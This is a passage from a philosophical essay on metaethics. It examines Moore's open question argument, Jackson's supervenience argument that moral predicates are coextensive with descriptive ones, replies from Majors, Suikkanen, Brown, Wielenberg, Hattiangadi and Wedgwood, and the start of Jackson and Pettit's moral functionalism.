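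William Frankena objected in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939) that the charge of fallacy assumes what Moore has to prove. A hedonist who says that goodness is pleasantness thinks they are one property, so Moore can't accuse the hedonist of confusing two properties without first showing that there are two. This objection to the charge seems right, but Moore may still have an independent argument that the properties are distinct. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, finds two arguments against naturalism in Moore's book and thinks that readers often treat them as one.

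### Definitions that double as advice

Suppose an evolutionist urges us to prefer one society to another because it is more evolved. We ask why we should prefer what is more evolved, and he answers that it is better, since "better" means "more evolved". He has then told us only that the more evolved society is more evolved, which is no reason to prefer it. Likewise, if "Pleasant things are good" is true by definition, it can't also give us a reason to pursue pleasure. Moore took this argument from his teacher Henry Sidgwick. Pigden calls it the barren tautology argument, a phrase he borrows from Bertrand Russell.

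Prior concludes that Moore exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism. A naturalist avoids the inconsistency by not offering the definition as advice. In an 1897 paper to the Cambridge Apostles, Russell suggested that the good is what we desire to desire. An addict may desire a drug and wish that he didn't, so by this test the drug is not good for him. Russell used the definition to explain why people tend to pursue what they think good, which is that they often do desire what they desire to desire. He wasn't urging anybody to pursue what they desire to desire, so it doesn't matter if "What we desire to desire is good" is a tautology.

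Pigden suspects that Moore invented the open question argument to deal with Russell's definition of "good" as "that which we desire to desire". The section containing the argument doesn't appear in Moore's 1898 draft, and its main target is this definition, which Moore doesn't attribute to anyone.

### The argument with "pleasant" as the definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Influence on Moore*, also by Pigden, breaks the argument into steps. With "pleasant" as the proposed definition of "good", it goes roughly as follows.

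1. "Are pleasant things good?" is an open question. Somebody who understands all the words can still wonder about the answer.
2. If two expressions have the same meaning, every competent speaker can see on reflection that they do.
3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
4. The meaning of a predicate is the property it stands for, so predicates with different meanings stand for different properties.
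5. So goodness is not pleasantness.

"Are bachelors unmarried?", by contrast, is not an open question. Moore asks readers to notice what they are thinking when they wonder whether pleasure is "after all good". He says in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that they will find they are not merely wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. He then invites them to try the same with any other definition. Russell's definition of good is what we desire to desire, so asking whether it is good to desire to desire something would mean asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore replies that we have nothing so complicated in mind.

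The argument is valid, so a naturalist has to reject at least one of its premises.

### Can we know in advance that every question is open?

The first premise is plausible for "pleasant". Someone who knows exactly what "pleasant" means can still wonder whether a torturer's enjoyment of his work is good in any way. But Moore wants to rule out every natural definition, including very long ones that nobody has yet written down. Finding the question open for a dozen definitions is some evidence that it will be open for the next one, but not proof.

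Frankena's complaint also applies to this premise on one reading. If "open" means that the meanings of the words don't settle the answer, the premise already implies that "good" does not mean "pleasant", and a hedonist who thinks it does will reject the premise. If "open" means only that competent speakers can wonder about the answer, the hedonist can accept the premise. Pigden denies that the argument begs the question, and on this weaker reading he seems to be right. But the argument then depends almost entirely on the second premise, which alone connects what speakers can wonder about with what their words mean.

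### The paradox of analysis

Against Professional Philosophy's *G. E. Moore's Open Question Argument Against the Naturalistic Fallacy* (2022) observes that a person might never wonder whether a bachelor is a bachelor, but briefly wonder whether a bachelor is an unmarried adult male. If every such difference in state of mind implied a difference in meaning, "unmarried adult male" would fail as a definition of "bachelor", and so would every other definition.

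The general problem is the paradox of analysis. Philosophers analyse concepts hoping to learn something. But if an analysis is correct, the two expressions it equates have the same meaning, and by Moore's second premise every competent speaker can already see this. So no analysis can be both correct and informative. C. H. Langford published the paradox in 1942, although Moore had probably discovered it himself. It was particularly awkward for Moore, who spent much of his career analysing concepts and never solved it.

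The natural response is to reject the second premise. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could state the rule. They may also follow rules for "good" that they can't state, so a definition that stated those rules correctly could surprise them. Pigden credits Casimir Lewy with first making this point against Moore, in a little-noticed 1964 paper. David Lewis relied on it in 1989 when he unknowingly revived a version of Russell's definition. According to McNaughton and Rawling, Frank Jackson similarly answers that we can sensibly doubt a complicated analysis of moral terms even if it is correct.

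A defender of Moore could say that the premise is about what speakers see after reflection, and that we haven't reflected enough. But if reflection can take years of philosophical work, a question's seeming open today is weak evidence that it will stay open.

Pigden thinks that a weaker argument survives. If some competent speakers can clearly conceive of something that fits a definition of "good" without being good, that is evidence against the definition, though not conclusive. He applies this test to Lewis's definition of the good as what we would desire to desire under ideal conditions. Martin Luther would have found it ridiculous to treat the desires of fallen human beings, even idealised ones, as a guide to the good. His view may be wrong, but it isn't self-contradictory. Lewis replied that such doubts are superficial until somebody describes a particular good that ideal people would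 not value. Pigden takes his example from science fiction, in which humanity spreads through the galaxy and ruins every planet it reaches. We can conceive that our extinction would then be good, but even ideal human beings would surely not come to want it.

Pigden accepts that he now has to take definitions one at a time. His method also works better on short definitions than on long ones. I can easily imagine something pleasant that is not good, but I could hardly trust my impression that something might satisfy all of a thousand-page definition and still not be good.

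### Two meanings, one property

So far the argument gives some reason to think that "good" doesn't mean the same as any simple natural predicate. Moore needs the fourth premise, that terms with different meanings refer to different properties, to draw a conclusion about goodness itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he either didn't distinguish the concept of goodness from the property or thought that whatever is true of one is true of the other.

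"Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, so the premise is false if they stand for the same property. Pigden names Bob Durrant, writing in 1970, as perhaps the first to point out that Moore needs the premise and that it depends on a theory that a predicate's meaning is just the property it stands for. In his comparison with yellow, Moore may be right that vibrations of light are not what we mean by "yellow", but that doesn't settle what yellow is.

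This reply freed the Cornell realists, a group of non-analytic naturalists that includes David Brink, to agree with Moore that "good" has no natural synonym and still look for the natural property that is identical to goodness.

At most, then, Moore's argument shows that moral and natural terms differ in meaning. McNaughton and Rawling, who are not naturalists, follow Derek Parfit in pointing out that a normative claim and a natural claim with different meanings might still report the same fact, or might report two very different facts.

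The naturalist still has to show that goodness is some natural property. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, including the hydrogen and oxygen it produces when an electric current passes through it. A naturalist needs comparable grounds for saying that "good" refers to one natural property rather than another, and what counts as grounds depends on what the meaning of "good" requires of that property. If the property only has to explain certain things about human life, some natural property may well qualify, but if it must have authority over people who don't care about it, perhaps none does. The supposed fallacy therefore becomes a disagreement about what moral words mean and what the world would have to contain for them to apply.

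Moore assumed that "good" refers to something real. He thought that anyone who asks "Is this good?" has a unique property in mind. But "phlogiston" also has its own meaning, and phlogiston does not exist. An error theorist can likewise agree with Moore that goodness is not pleasantness and add that nothing is good.

### The question of what to do

Some philosophers think that Moore noticed something real but misdescribed it. Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton argued in 1992 that the question stays open because moral judgements guide action. Darwall develops this idea in *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics* (2025). If I ask whether I ought to take a job, I am making up my mind. I consider facts such as the salary and the hours, but I can know all such facts and still have to decide. However somebody describes an option in natural terms, I can still ask whether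 to choose it. In 1942, three years after his attack on Moore, Frankena similarly suggested that ethical judgements seem irreducible because, in making them, we seem to be saying that somebody ought to do something.

This explanation fills a gap in Moore's first premise by covering definitions that nobody has thought of yet. It also gives a partial answer to the paradox of analysis. A child who can pick out circles may be surprised to learn that every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre, but once she understands the definition she stops wondering whether it is right. But if the question about goodness is partly about what to do, thinking more about the definition may never settle it.

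But the explanation doesn't support Moore's own view that goodness is a simple non-natural property. If I can always ask what to do about a thing with a given property, I can also ask it about a thing with a simple non-natural one. Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare concluded that ethical judgements have a different function from descriptions, and Darwall, Gibbard and Railton called non-cognitivism "the real beneficiary of the open question argument".

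A naturalist can respond by building the connection with action into the definition. On Michael Smith's account, the right act is the one we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. If a woman believes that she would want to visit her mother if she were fully rational, that belief bears directly on what she does, and there is something incoherent about her if she disregards it. The problem is how to define "rational". If it means "responding to reasons as one ought", the definition of "right" contains a normative word and is not a natural one. If it means something like "consistent and well informed", the definition is natural, but a consistent and well-informed person might want something terrible, so it again seems an open question whether the act that person would want is right.

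A naturalist can also deny that terms which guide action differently must ascribe different properties. If a neighbour tells me that number 12 is on fire, I may do nothing until I realise that number 12 is my house. "Number 12 is on fire" and "My house is on fire" affect me differently, but they describe the same fire. Perhaps "lowers total happiness" and "wrong" likewise ascribe the same property, although only "wrong" is used to settle what to do. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who argues from action-guidance alone. It doesn't answer philosophers who say that the property of wrongness, and not just the word "wrong", has to bear on what everybody should do.

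### Having a property because of another

McNaughton and Rawling argue directly about properties. If Anne's reading to Betty would please them both and make nobody less happy, then Anne has a reason to read to Betty, and she has it *because* reading would please them. But if one property holds because of another, they say, the two are distinct, at least on one relevant conception of properties. The same objection would apply to any natural property a naturalist proposed. They allow that it is a natural fact that reading would please Anne and Betty, but they think the further fact that this is a reason is not natural.

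An advantage of the argument is that it doesn't depend on what speakers find obvious. But "because" doesn't always connect two different properties. We can say that the liquid in the glass is water because it is H2O, and nobody infers that being water is something more than being H2O. In that sentence "because" introduces what being water consists in. A naturalist can say that it does the same in the sentence about Anne, so McNaughton and Rawling need a reason to think it doesn't.

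### Rivers, sonnets and reasons

Parfit thought that some identities are impossible, whatever research might find. In *What Normativity Cannot Be*, Bedke (2020) describes Parfit's argument from examples. We don't need to investigate whether rivers are sonnets, or whether heat is a shade of blue, because our concepts already exclude it. Parfit held that our concepts also exclude the identity of any normative property with a natural one. He could accept that water is H2O because the ordinary concept of water allows for a discovery about what water is made of, but he thought the concept of a reason does not allow for the discovery that being a reason is a natural property. David Enoch similarly holds that normative facts are "just too different" from natural ones.

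Naturalists can answer that things often seem too different to be the same until somebody explains the connection. Heat, for example, doesn't seem much like the motion of molecules. We can be sure that rivers are not sonnets because we know that a river is a body of moving water and a sonnet is made of words. To be equally sure about reasons, we would have to know what it is to be a reason just by having the concept. Bedke thinks that Parfit's argument can be improved, but that the best and perhaps only plausible version needs this assumption, that normative concepts reveal the nature of the properties they aim to ascribe. He calls it highly controversial in *What Normativity Cannot Be*. The assumption resembles Moore's second premise but is more ambitious, because Moore assumed only that speakers could see what their words mean. Someone who rejects Moore's premise because of the paradox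 of analysis will probably want a very good argument before accepting Bedke's.

David Copp, a naturalist, has a different reply, which distinguishes two ways of counting facts. The fact that water is water and the fact that water is H2O are the same *worldly* fact, but they are two *propositional* facts, or true propositions, and only the second was a discovery. Suppose that acts are wrong if and only if they undermine the general welfare. According to Copp, an act's being wrong and its undermining the general welfare would then be one worldly fact but two propositional facts. He allows that if facts are counted as true propositions, a naturalist can agree that normative facts are not natural.

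Parfit had earlier called normative naturalism "close to nihilism". In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) withdraws this charge against Copp's view. He reads Copp as accepting some non-natural normative facts, and he thinks that such facts, like mathematical ones, add nothing weighty to what exists. He also suggests that we can count properties in two ways. In a coarse sense, necessarily coextensive predicates always ascribe one property, as intensionalists say of "triangular" and "trilateral", while in a finer sense they may ascribe two. Parfit thinks that wrongness and undermining the general welfare could be one property in the coarse sense and two in the finer, but Copp rejects the finer sense.

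Parfit may agree with Copp less than he appears to. The two propositional facts about water differ, but that doesn't show that any fact about water lies outside chemistry, and a naturalist can say the same about two propositional facts about wrongness. But if we count properties in the coarse sense, the naturalist no longer has to answer Moore's argument about meaning. It would be enough to show that some natural predicate applies to exactly the wrong acts in every possible case.

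## The argument that every moral predicate has a coextensive natural one

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson argues that some purely descriptive predicate applies to all and only wrong acts in every possible case, and that wrongness is therefore a descriptive property. He doesn't identify the predicate, but derives its existence from supervenience, which nearly all his opponents accept. If the argument works, accepting supervenience commits non-naturalists to giving up their view.

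### What supervenience is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* starts with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement might match the first in how much the manager took, how he took it, how far his customers trusted him, what he did with the money and everything that happened afterwards. It seems that the second could not be right if the first was wrong. Anyone who insisted that it was right would have to identify some difference between the two besides its being right.

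Philosophers follow R. M. Hare in saying that the moral supervenes on the descriptive, meaning that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ descriptively. The reverse does not hold, since embezzlement and arson are very different acts but can both be wrong. Supervenience in this sense only describes a pattern, without explaining it.

Weak supervenience compares only acts in the same possible world. It allows for one world in which an act is right exactly when it maximises happiness and another in which an act is right exactly when it satisfies Kant's categorical imperative, even if people do the same things in both. Strong supervenience compares acts across worlds and rules this out. Schmitt and Schroeder (2009), in *supervenience arguments under relaxed assumptions*, give a formula for strong supervenience that comes to this when "wrong" is the only moral predicate:

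□∀x[Wx → ∃G(Gx ∧ □∀y(Gy → Wy))]

Here x and y stand for acts, Wx means that x is wrong, and G stands for a complete descriptive way for an act to be. The box □ means "necessarily", or "in every possible world", ∀x means "for every x", ∃G means "there is some G", → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". The formula therefore means that, necessarily, if an act is wrong, then there is some complete descriptive way that it is, and necessarily every act that is that way is wrong. The second box extends the claim to other worlds, and deleting it leaves weak supervenience.

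### From a list to a predicate

Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, sets out a simplified version of Jackson's derivation, using rightness as the example. For wrongness it goes as follows.

1. Describe every possible act completely in descriptive terms, including its relations to everything else in its world.
2. Collect the descriptions of the wrong acts and call them D1, D2, D3 and so on.
3. Join them with "or" to make one long predicate, "is D1 or D2 or D3 or …".
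4. Every possible wrong act satisfies this predicate, because its own description is on the list.
5. Every possible act that satisfies the predicate is wrong. An act that fits D1 matches some possible wrong act in every descriptive respect, so if it were not wrong, two acts would differ morally without differing descriptively.
6. So "is wrong" and the long predicate apply to the same acts in every possible case.

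Suppose, for example, that the only possible acts are drives along a road in Britain or France, and that the only descriptive features of a drive are whether the driver keeps to the left and whether the road is in Britain. A drive then has four possible complete descriptions.

| Keeps to the left | In Britain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

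Joining the two descriptions marked wrong gives "keeps to the left in France or keeps to the right in Britain", which applies to exactly the wrong acts. Neither the side of the road nor the country is enough alone, since keeping to the left is wrong in France but not in Britain. The example also shows why the derivation needs supervenience. If one drive on the left in France were wrong and another were not, the list would either cover an act that isn't wrong or miss one that is, depending on whether it included that description.

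The derivation works whichever acts are wrong. Four kinds of act can be sorted into wrong and not wrong in sixteen ways, and each way has its own descriptive predicate. If no possible act is wrong, "wrong" is coextensive with a descriptive predicate that applies to nothing, such as "keeps to the left and does not keep to the left". An error theorist can therefore accept the result, and Bart Streumer uses it in an argument for error theory.

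Real acts have many more features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 complete descriptions, twenty give over a million, and a description that covers an act's relations to its whole world may well be infinitely long. Jackson allows that the predicate may be infinite too. Brandom (2006) points out in the course notes *Jackson—Week 6* that even an infinite list of descriptions may be incomplete. If a particle can be at any point along a line, there are more possible worlds than whole numbers, so any list numbered D1, D2, D3 and so on would leave some descriptions out. Brandom wonders what a language with such a predicate would look like.

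The reasoning in steps 4 and 5 still works if the list of descriptions is infinite, because it considers one act at a time. But nobody could write or understand the predicate, so it may be better to speak of the property of fitting one of the descriptions. Nobody could memorise the list either, and its members may or may not share a pattern that a person could learn. In the small example they do, since the drivers who act wrongly are all going against the traffic.

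### Does the same extension mean the same property?

So far the argument establishes only that every moral predicate is necessarily coextensive with a descriptive one. To conclude that wrongness is a descriptive property, Jackson adds the intensionalists' principle that any two necessarily coextensive predicates ascribe the same property.

The standard test case is the pair "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle". Being equilateral is generally different from being equiangular, because a rectangle can have equal angles and unequal sides. But no possible triangle has equal sides without equal angles, or the reverse. Jackson holds that the two phrases are two ways of thinking about one property. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, answers that sides are not angles, so having equal sides and having equal angles are plainly two properties even in a triangle.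 He thinks Jackson comes close to begging the question by insisting otherwise. He also objects that Jackson's principle allows only one property that everything must have, so that being identical to itself and being either round or not round, for example, would have to be the same property.

Suikkanen describes Elliott Sober's argument that coextensive properties can be distinct. In Sober's example, one machine reacts to any closed figure with straight sides, and another reacts to anything with three angles. A triangle sets off both. Sober claims that its being a closed straight-sided figure with three sides sets off the first machine, while its being one with three angles sets off the second, so the two properties have different effects and must be distinct. Suikkanen finds this argument appealing but controversial. A defender of Jackson can reply that the first machine detects straight-sidedness,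 which squares also have, and the second detects three-angledness, which some open figures also have. Since these properties are not coextensive, Jackson's defender does not claim they are the same.

Jackson and Streumer worry about multiplying properties, because people can invent endless predicates that apply to the same things in every world, and it would be absurd if each ascribed a new property. Non-naturalists can reply that only some of these predicates do, but they then need to explain which ones, and intuitions about triangles don't provide that explanation.

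Suikkanen looks for a criterion in Leibniz's law, according to which things are identical if and only if they share all their properties. Properties can have properties too. Redness, for example, has the property of being a colour. Jackson's principle is therefore true if necessarily coextensive properties can never differ in their own properties. This would follow from the theory that a property is just a function that assigns a set of things to each possible world. On this theory, being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle are the same property, because they assign the same set to each world.

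The theory needs an account of what functions, sets and possible worlds are, which may be awkward for a naturalist. It also seems to count any random selection of objects from each world as a property. And its defenders must explain what makes sentences such as "Ann prefers kindness over honesty" true, since these appear to be about properties themselves. Suikkanen claims only that Jackson's argument needs a solution to these problems, not that they are insoluble.

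Without such a theory, the non-naturalist can say that rightness has properties the long disjunctive property lacks. Suikkanen lists three that non-naturalists commonly mention.

- People can know by reflection that an act is right, whereas finding out that it fits one of the complete descriptions would take an enormous amount of observation.
- An act is right because of a few of its features, such as making somebody happy, whereas every one of its features counts equally towards its fitting a complete description.
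- Rightness is normative, which no natural property is.

The first difference is weak, since by the same reasoning water would not be H2O. Streumer suggested to Suikkanen that all three belong to the concept of rightness, not to the property. Suikkanen calls this a category mistake, because acts are right in virtue of their features, but no act has the *concept* of rightness in virtue of anything. He has a point about the second difference, which resembles McNaughton and Rawling's argument about Anne and Betty. A naturalist can answer it only by giving another account of "because".

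Suikkanen's main conclusion doesn't require any of the three differences to be real. A non-naturalist already believes in at least one of them. If Jackson assumes the principle that coextensive properties are identical, he assumes that she is wrong, which is what he set out to show. If he has an independent argument that she is wrong, he no longer needs the principle.

One of Jackson's independent arguments is that wrongness would be an "ethical idler" if it were a non-descriptive property. If an act will kill many people and save nobody, that is reason enough not to do it, whether or not the act also has some extra property. Suikkanen replies that the long disjunctive property is just as idle, because if the deaths are reason enough, the act's fitting one item on an infinite list adds nothing either. He suggests that an act's being wrong implies that it has other features that are reasons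 against it, and need not be a further reason itself.

Jackson also asks why some descriptive properties should have a non-descriptive companion while others have none. Majors compares this to geology, where some arrangements of particles make up a mountain and others make up nothing of interest to a geologist, and thinks we can accept this as a basic fact about the world. Suikkanen answers more specifically that a moral property accompanies a long disjunction only when everything that satisfies it has morally significant features of the right sort. For example, saving a life can be a reason for an act, but lasting 28 seconds normally can't. This answer uses moral knowledge to say where the moral properties are, which a non-naturalist will readily accept but Jackson will probably find unhelpful.

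### Is the long predicate really descriptive?

Majors has a separate objection, which would apply even if coextensive predicates always ascribed the same property. He argues that a property belongs to a given kind only if we can pick it out with the vocabulary of that kind, as physicists can pick out electrons in the language of physics. But nobody could compile Jackson's list without first knowing which acts are wrong. Majors concludes that the property the list picks out is not a natural one. He thinks that Jackson commits a "supervenience fallacy" when he infers that moral facts are nothing more than descriptive facts from the claim that the descriptive facts fix the moral ones.

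The objection rests on a confusion between compiling a list and understanding it. Someone with no moral concepts could write out all sixteen predicates for the driving example. One of them would be coextensive with "wrong" and contain no moral word, although she wouldn't know which one. No one could write out an infinite list, but that limit has nothing to do with morality.

Majors also says that the members of a natural kind must have something in common that is visible at the natural level, and this version of his requirement is harder to dismiss. All beliefs have something in common psychologically but perhaps nothing in common physically, and he thinks morally good things are likewise united only by being good. But this depends on which moral theory is true. If acts are wrong exactly when they lower total happiness, the descriptions on the list have a plain natural feature in common.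 Suikkanen notes that the claim that good things share no natural feature needs support from a view on which many different things matter morally or on which morality has no general principles. Majors therefore can't refute Jackson without first settling much of ethics.

### Brown's version: no redundant properties

Campbell Brown's 2011 argument replaces the principle about coextensive predicates with a claim about economy. Wielenberg (2011), in *The Failure of Brown’s New Supervenience Argument*, reports it in these steps, slightly reworded here.

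1. Ethical properties supervene on descriptive properties.
2. If they do, any ethical property that is not descriptive is redundant, meaning that it does no work in distinguishing possibilities.
3. No properties are redundant.
4. So all ethical properties are descriptive.

A property is redundant if we can distinguish all the same possible worlds without it. If we delete the last column of the driving table, the four rows still differ, so wrongness is redundant. By the same test, so is the property of keeping to the left in France or to the right in Britain. Brown deals with such cases by restricting his claim to simple properties. He says that once we have accepted being red and being square, accepting the complex property of being both requires no further commitment. The restricted claim still rules out wrongness as the non-naturalist understands it, if that property is simple.

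Brown defends the third premise with a version of Occam's razor, on which we should posit only as many properties as we need to distinguish possibilities. Wielenberg replies that there can be other good reasons to believe in a property. If the God of traditional monotheism exists in every possible world and necessarily believes all and only truths, then being true and being believed by God are necessarily coextensive, and we could drop either property without losing any distinction between possibilities. If no property is redundant, one of these two does not exist, and since there are some truths, there is no such God. Wielenberg thinks this is far too quick a way to refute theism.

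Wielenberg's other example is Colin McGinn's view of consciousness. McGinn holds that certain brain states logically entail conscious experiences, although humans cannot understand how, and that these experiences are something new and simple in the world. If he is right, the felt quality of pain is a simple, redundant property. McGinn may be wrong, but showing that would require answering his reasons, which have nothing to do with distinguishing possibilities. Non-naturalists have reasons of that sort too. Michael Huemer says that we see intuitively that certain events are good, and David Enoch argues that people cannot deliberate without assuming irreducibly normative truths. Wielenberg endorses neither claim and says only that Brown hasn't answered them.

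This reply seems right, and the driving table adds to it. Anyone who knows that a drive is in Britain and that it is wrong can work out that the driver is on the right. In that example, being on the left is as redundant as wrongness, and Occam's razor gives us no reason to give up one rather than the other. (Moral facts seldom allow us to work out descriptive ones so neatly.) We would keep the property of being on the left because we can see which side a car is on. That reason doesn't depend on what the property distinguishes, and Huemer claims to have the same kind of reason to believe in goodness.

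### How much supervenience the derivation needs

Jackson himself starts from global supervenience, the claim that any two worlds exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike ethically. He works out the derivation explicitly for sentences. For a sentence such as "Somebody acts wrongly", he collects the worlds where it is true, describes each completely and joins the descriptions with "or". He then says that the same reasoning applies to predicates.

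Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that coextensive predicates follow only from supervenience claims that are stronger than Jackson's and, he thinks, more dubious. Schmitt and Schroeder also doubt that Jackson can move from sentences to predicates without the controversial assumption that global supervenience entails strong supervenience.

To see the gap, suppose a universe has two halves that match in every detail, and the same lie is told in each half, but only one of the lies is wrong. This is consistent with global supervenience as long as every universe with that descriptive pattern also contains one wrong lie and one that isn't. But the two lies have the same complete description, so putting it on the list would count both as wrong, and leaving it off would count neither.

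The objection shows that Jackson's stated premise is too weak, but it hardly helps his opponents. Hardly anyone would believe that one lie was wrong and a lie exactly like it was not, for the same reason as in the case of the bank manager. Suikkanen grants strong supervenience and argues that Jackson's argument still fails.

### Supervenes on what?

It is hard to say what the moral supervenes on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Nicholas Sturgeon's work, considers several candidates and finds a problem with each.

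If the moral supervenes on the *natural*, two worlds that are alike in every natural respect must be alike in every moral respect. But perhaps there could be supernatural beings who treat one another well in one world and badly in another, even though the two worlds are alike in every natural respect.

If the ethical supervenes on the *non-ethical*, ghosts and gods no longer pose a problem, but some naturalist theories do. Suppose that goodness is pleasantness and that pleasantness is a fundamental feature of experience, so that two situations could differ only in how pleasant they were. Pleasantness would then be an ethical property, because it is goodness. The two situations would therefore differ ethically without any non-ethical difference. A premise that is supposed to be common ground shouldn't rule out this theory, even if one doesn't believe it.

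If the moral supervenes on *all* properties, the claim is trivially true, since a moral difference is itself a difference.

Jackson avoids some of these problems by starting from words. "Pleasant" is a descriptive word whatever goodness turns out to be, and words for gods and ghosts can be descriptive too. But because he starts from words, his conclusion is strictly that wrongness is a descriptive property, which need not be a natural one. His claim also depends on how much the descriptive vocabulary can express. Brandom imagines a vocabulary in which people can only distinguish things with a mass of at least one gram from everything else, and the moral clearly does not supervene on what they could say with it. English is much richer, but that doesn't prove that it has words for every difference that might matter morally.

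Brandom adds that the boundary of the descriptive is unclear. "She believes that killing is wrong" appears to describe a person, and "Her belief is true" appears to describe her belief. If both sentences are descriptive, we can trivially state a moral fact in descriptive words, and Jackson's conclusion is uninteresting. Brandom thinks the only way to avoid this is to say that "true" is not descriptive when it applies to something that is not itself descriptive. Jackson's policy of counting doubtful words as normative probably handles this case, but it also shrinks the descriptive vocabulary on which the moral has to supervene.

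### Could the moral facts have been different?

Someone who thinks that wrongness is a distinct property also has to explain why it can't vary independently of descriptive properties. Schmitt and Schroeder use toy blocks to illustrate the problem. If some blocks are red and round and others are blue and square, there could also have been a red square block, because colour and shape are different properties and can combine in new ways. A naturalist can easily explain why wrongness doesn't combine with descriptive properties in this way, since they think wrongness is a descriptive property, and nothing can vary independently of itself. This argument for naturalism is more cautious than Jackson's. It doesn't need the principle about coextensive predicates, but it proves less, because a non-naturalist might find another explanation.

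Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, thinks non-naturalists should reject strong supervenience. Suppose utilitarianism is true, so that the driver of a runaway trolley may kill one person to save five. We can still conceive of a world with exactly the same natural facts in which deontology is true and the driver may not do so. Deontologists may be mistaken, but they aren't contradicting themselves or misusing the word "permitted". Hattiangadi argues that if a moral claim of this kind is conceivable in this sense, it is also possible.

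The usual objection to inferring possibility from conceivability is that we can conceive of water without H2O, although it is impossible. But this example depends on "water" referring to H2O, and a non-naturalist can't say that moral words refer to natural properties in the same way. She might say instead that the basic moral principles are simply necessary. Hattiangadi answers that this necessity needs support, and that each way of supporting it connects the moral to the natural too closely for a non-naturalist to accept.

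This last answer is open to doubt. For some mathematical claims, nobody can find a contradiction in either the claim or its denial, yet whichever is true is necessarily true. Hattiangadi mentions the problem in a note but sets it aside because she thinks moral truths are not relevantly similar to mathematical ones. A non-naturalist like Parfit, who likens the two, will disagree.

It is also hard to imagine a world in which Hitler did everything he did and did nothing wrong. Hattiangadi suggests that moral disgust may stop us from imagining it. She adds that some such cases may really be impossible, but that one harmless exception, like the trolley case, is enough to refute strong supervenience.

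Gideon Rosen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which Hattiangadi summarises. Suppose that every necessary truth is necessary because of what things essentially are. Strong supervenience implies that, necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it fits one of the descriptions on Jackson's list. The most obvious source of this necessity is the nature of wrongness itself, but then the list defines wrongness in natural terms, and non-naturalism is false. It would be odd to trace the necessity to the nature of some natural property instead, since what it is to be a proton, for example, has nothing to do with wrongness. So non-naturalists who accept this account of necessity should give up strong supervenience.

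Both philosophers replace it with something weaker. Rosen calls a principle normatively necessary, roughly, if it would still have held whatever the non-normative facts had been. Hattiangadi uses this to explain why anyone exactly like Martin Luther King would also have been a good person. When we imagine such a person, we keep our actual moral principles fixed, and two worlds with the same principles and the same natural facts must have the same moral facts.

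Much of Jackson's derivation still holds after this change. For every world there is still a long predicate that applies to exactly the wrong acts in that world, and the same predicate works in every world that shares its moral principles. But worlds with different principles may require a different predicate, so the principle about *necessarily* coextensive predicates no longer applies. The non-naturalist must then accept that nothing explains why one set of principles holds in our world and another elsewhere. Hattiangadi replies that many philosophers accept the same about the laws of nature. Still, someone who was sure that the second bank manager must have done wrong probably meant that he would have done wrong in any world.

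### Possible from where?

Ralph Wedgwood has tried to keep strong supervenience without the long predicate by changing the logic of possibility. He drops the assumption, made in the standard system S5, that whatever is possible is possible from the standpoint of every possible world.

Suppose nobody has ever driven on the right in Britain. On a view like Wedgwood's, there could be a world where somebody does and it is wrong, and another where somebody does and it isn't, though neither world is possible relative to the other. The formula for strong supervenience is still true, because an act in any world has the same moral status as every descriptively matching act in the worlds possible relative to that world. But both worlds are possible relative to the actual world, so the list can't correctly include or omit the description "keeps to the right in Britain".

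Schmitt and Schroeder show that a descriptive predicate can still guarantee wrongness. If any actual act is wrong, then necessarily every act that matches it in all descriptive respects is wrong, so we can form such a predicate by joining the descriptions of all the actual wrong acts with "or". But this long predicate may miss possible wrong acts of kinds that nobody has performed, so it need not be necessarily coextensive with "wrong". The argument from toy blocks also remains, since even a one-way guarantee needs an explanation. Wedgwood's explanation is that moral properties supervene by their nature, and that what happens to be wrong in our world settles the rest.

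To avoid Jackson's result in this way, Wedgwood has to accept that, for some complete description, an act could have fitted it and been wrong, and could also have fitted it and not been wrong. Schmitt and Schroeder find this extremely implausible, and they point out that it undermines the intuition that made supervenience attractive. They reject S5 themselves, so they can't be relying on it out of habit.

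## Moral functionalism: defining moral terms by their role

Jackson's derivation shows that some descriptive predicate applies to exactly the wrong acts, but it doesn't explain how the word "wrong" came to refer to the property that predicate expresses. To explain this, Jackson has a separate theory, moral functionalism, which he developed with Philip Pettit. They took the idea from the philosophy of mind, where analytical functionalists define pain as the state that injuries typically cause and that typically makes people wince and seek relief. Jackson and Pettit similarly hold that a moral word refers to whatever property plays a certain part in ordinary moral thinking.

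### Three kinds of principle

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, call ordinary moral opinion "folk morality" and sort its principles into three kinds of clause. Input clauses lead from a description without moral words to a moral verdict, as in "Killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral words with one another, as in the principles that people deserve blame only for doing wrong and that it is normally wrong to take something that another person has a right to. Output clauses connect moral judgements with behaviour, as when people who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. Philosophers dispute nearly every clause, but Jackson and Pettit think it obvious that folk morality contains clauses of each kind.

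Jackson and Pettit argue that these clauses give moral words their meanings, because people argue about the clauses when they argue about moral theories. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Their critics object that this would sometimes allow us to punish an innocent person, that it never allows us to do less than the best, and that nobody could live up to it. These objections concern an input clause, an internal role clause and an output clause, respectively. They say it would be "game over" if utilitarians answered every such objection convincingly, because the clauses fix what "right" means.

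This argument is weaker than it looks, because evidence can also end a debate without defining anything. If a patient has every symptom of measles and tests positive for the virus, doctors stop arguing about the diagnosis, but "measles" doesn't mean "the illness with those symptoms". An opponent can say that the clauses are our best evidence about rightness and leave open how to define it.

### A theory with three principles and two moral terms

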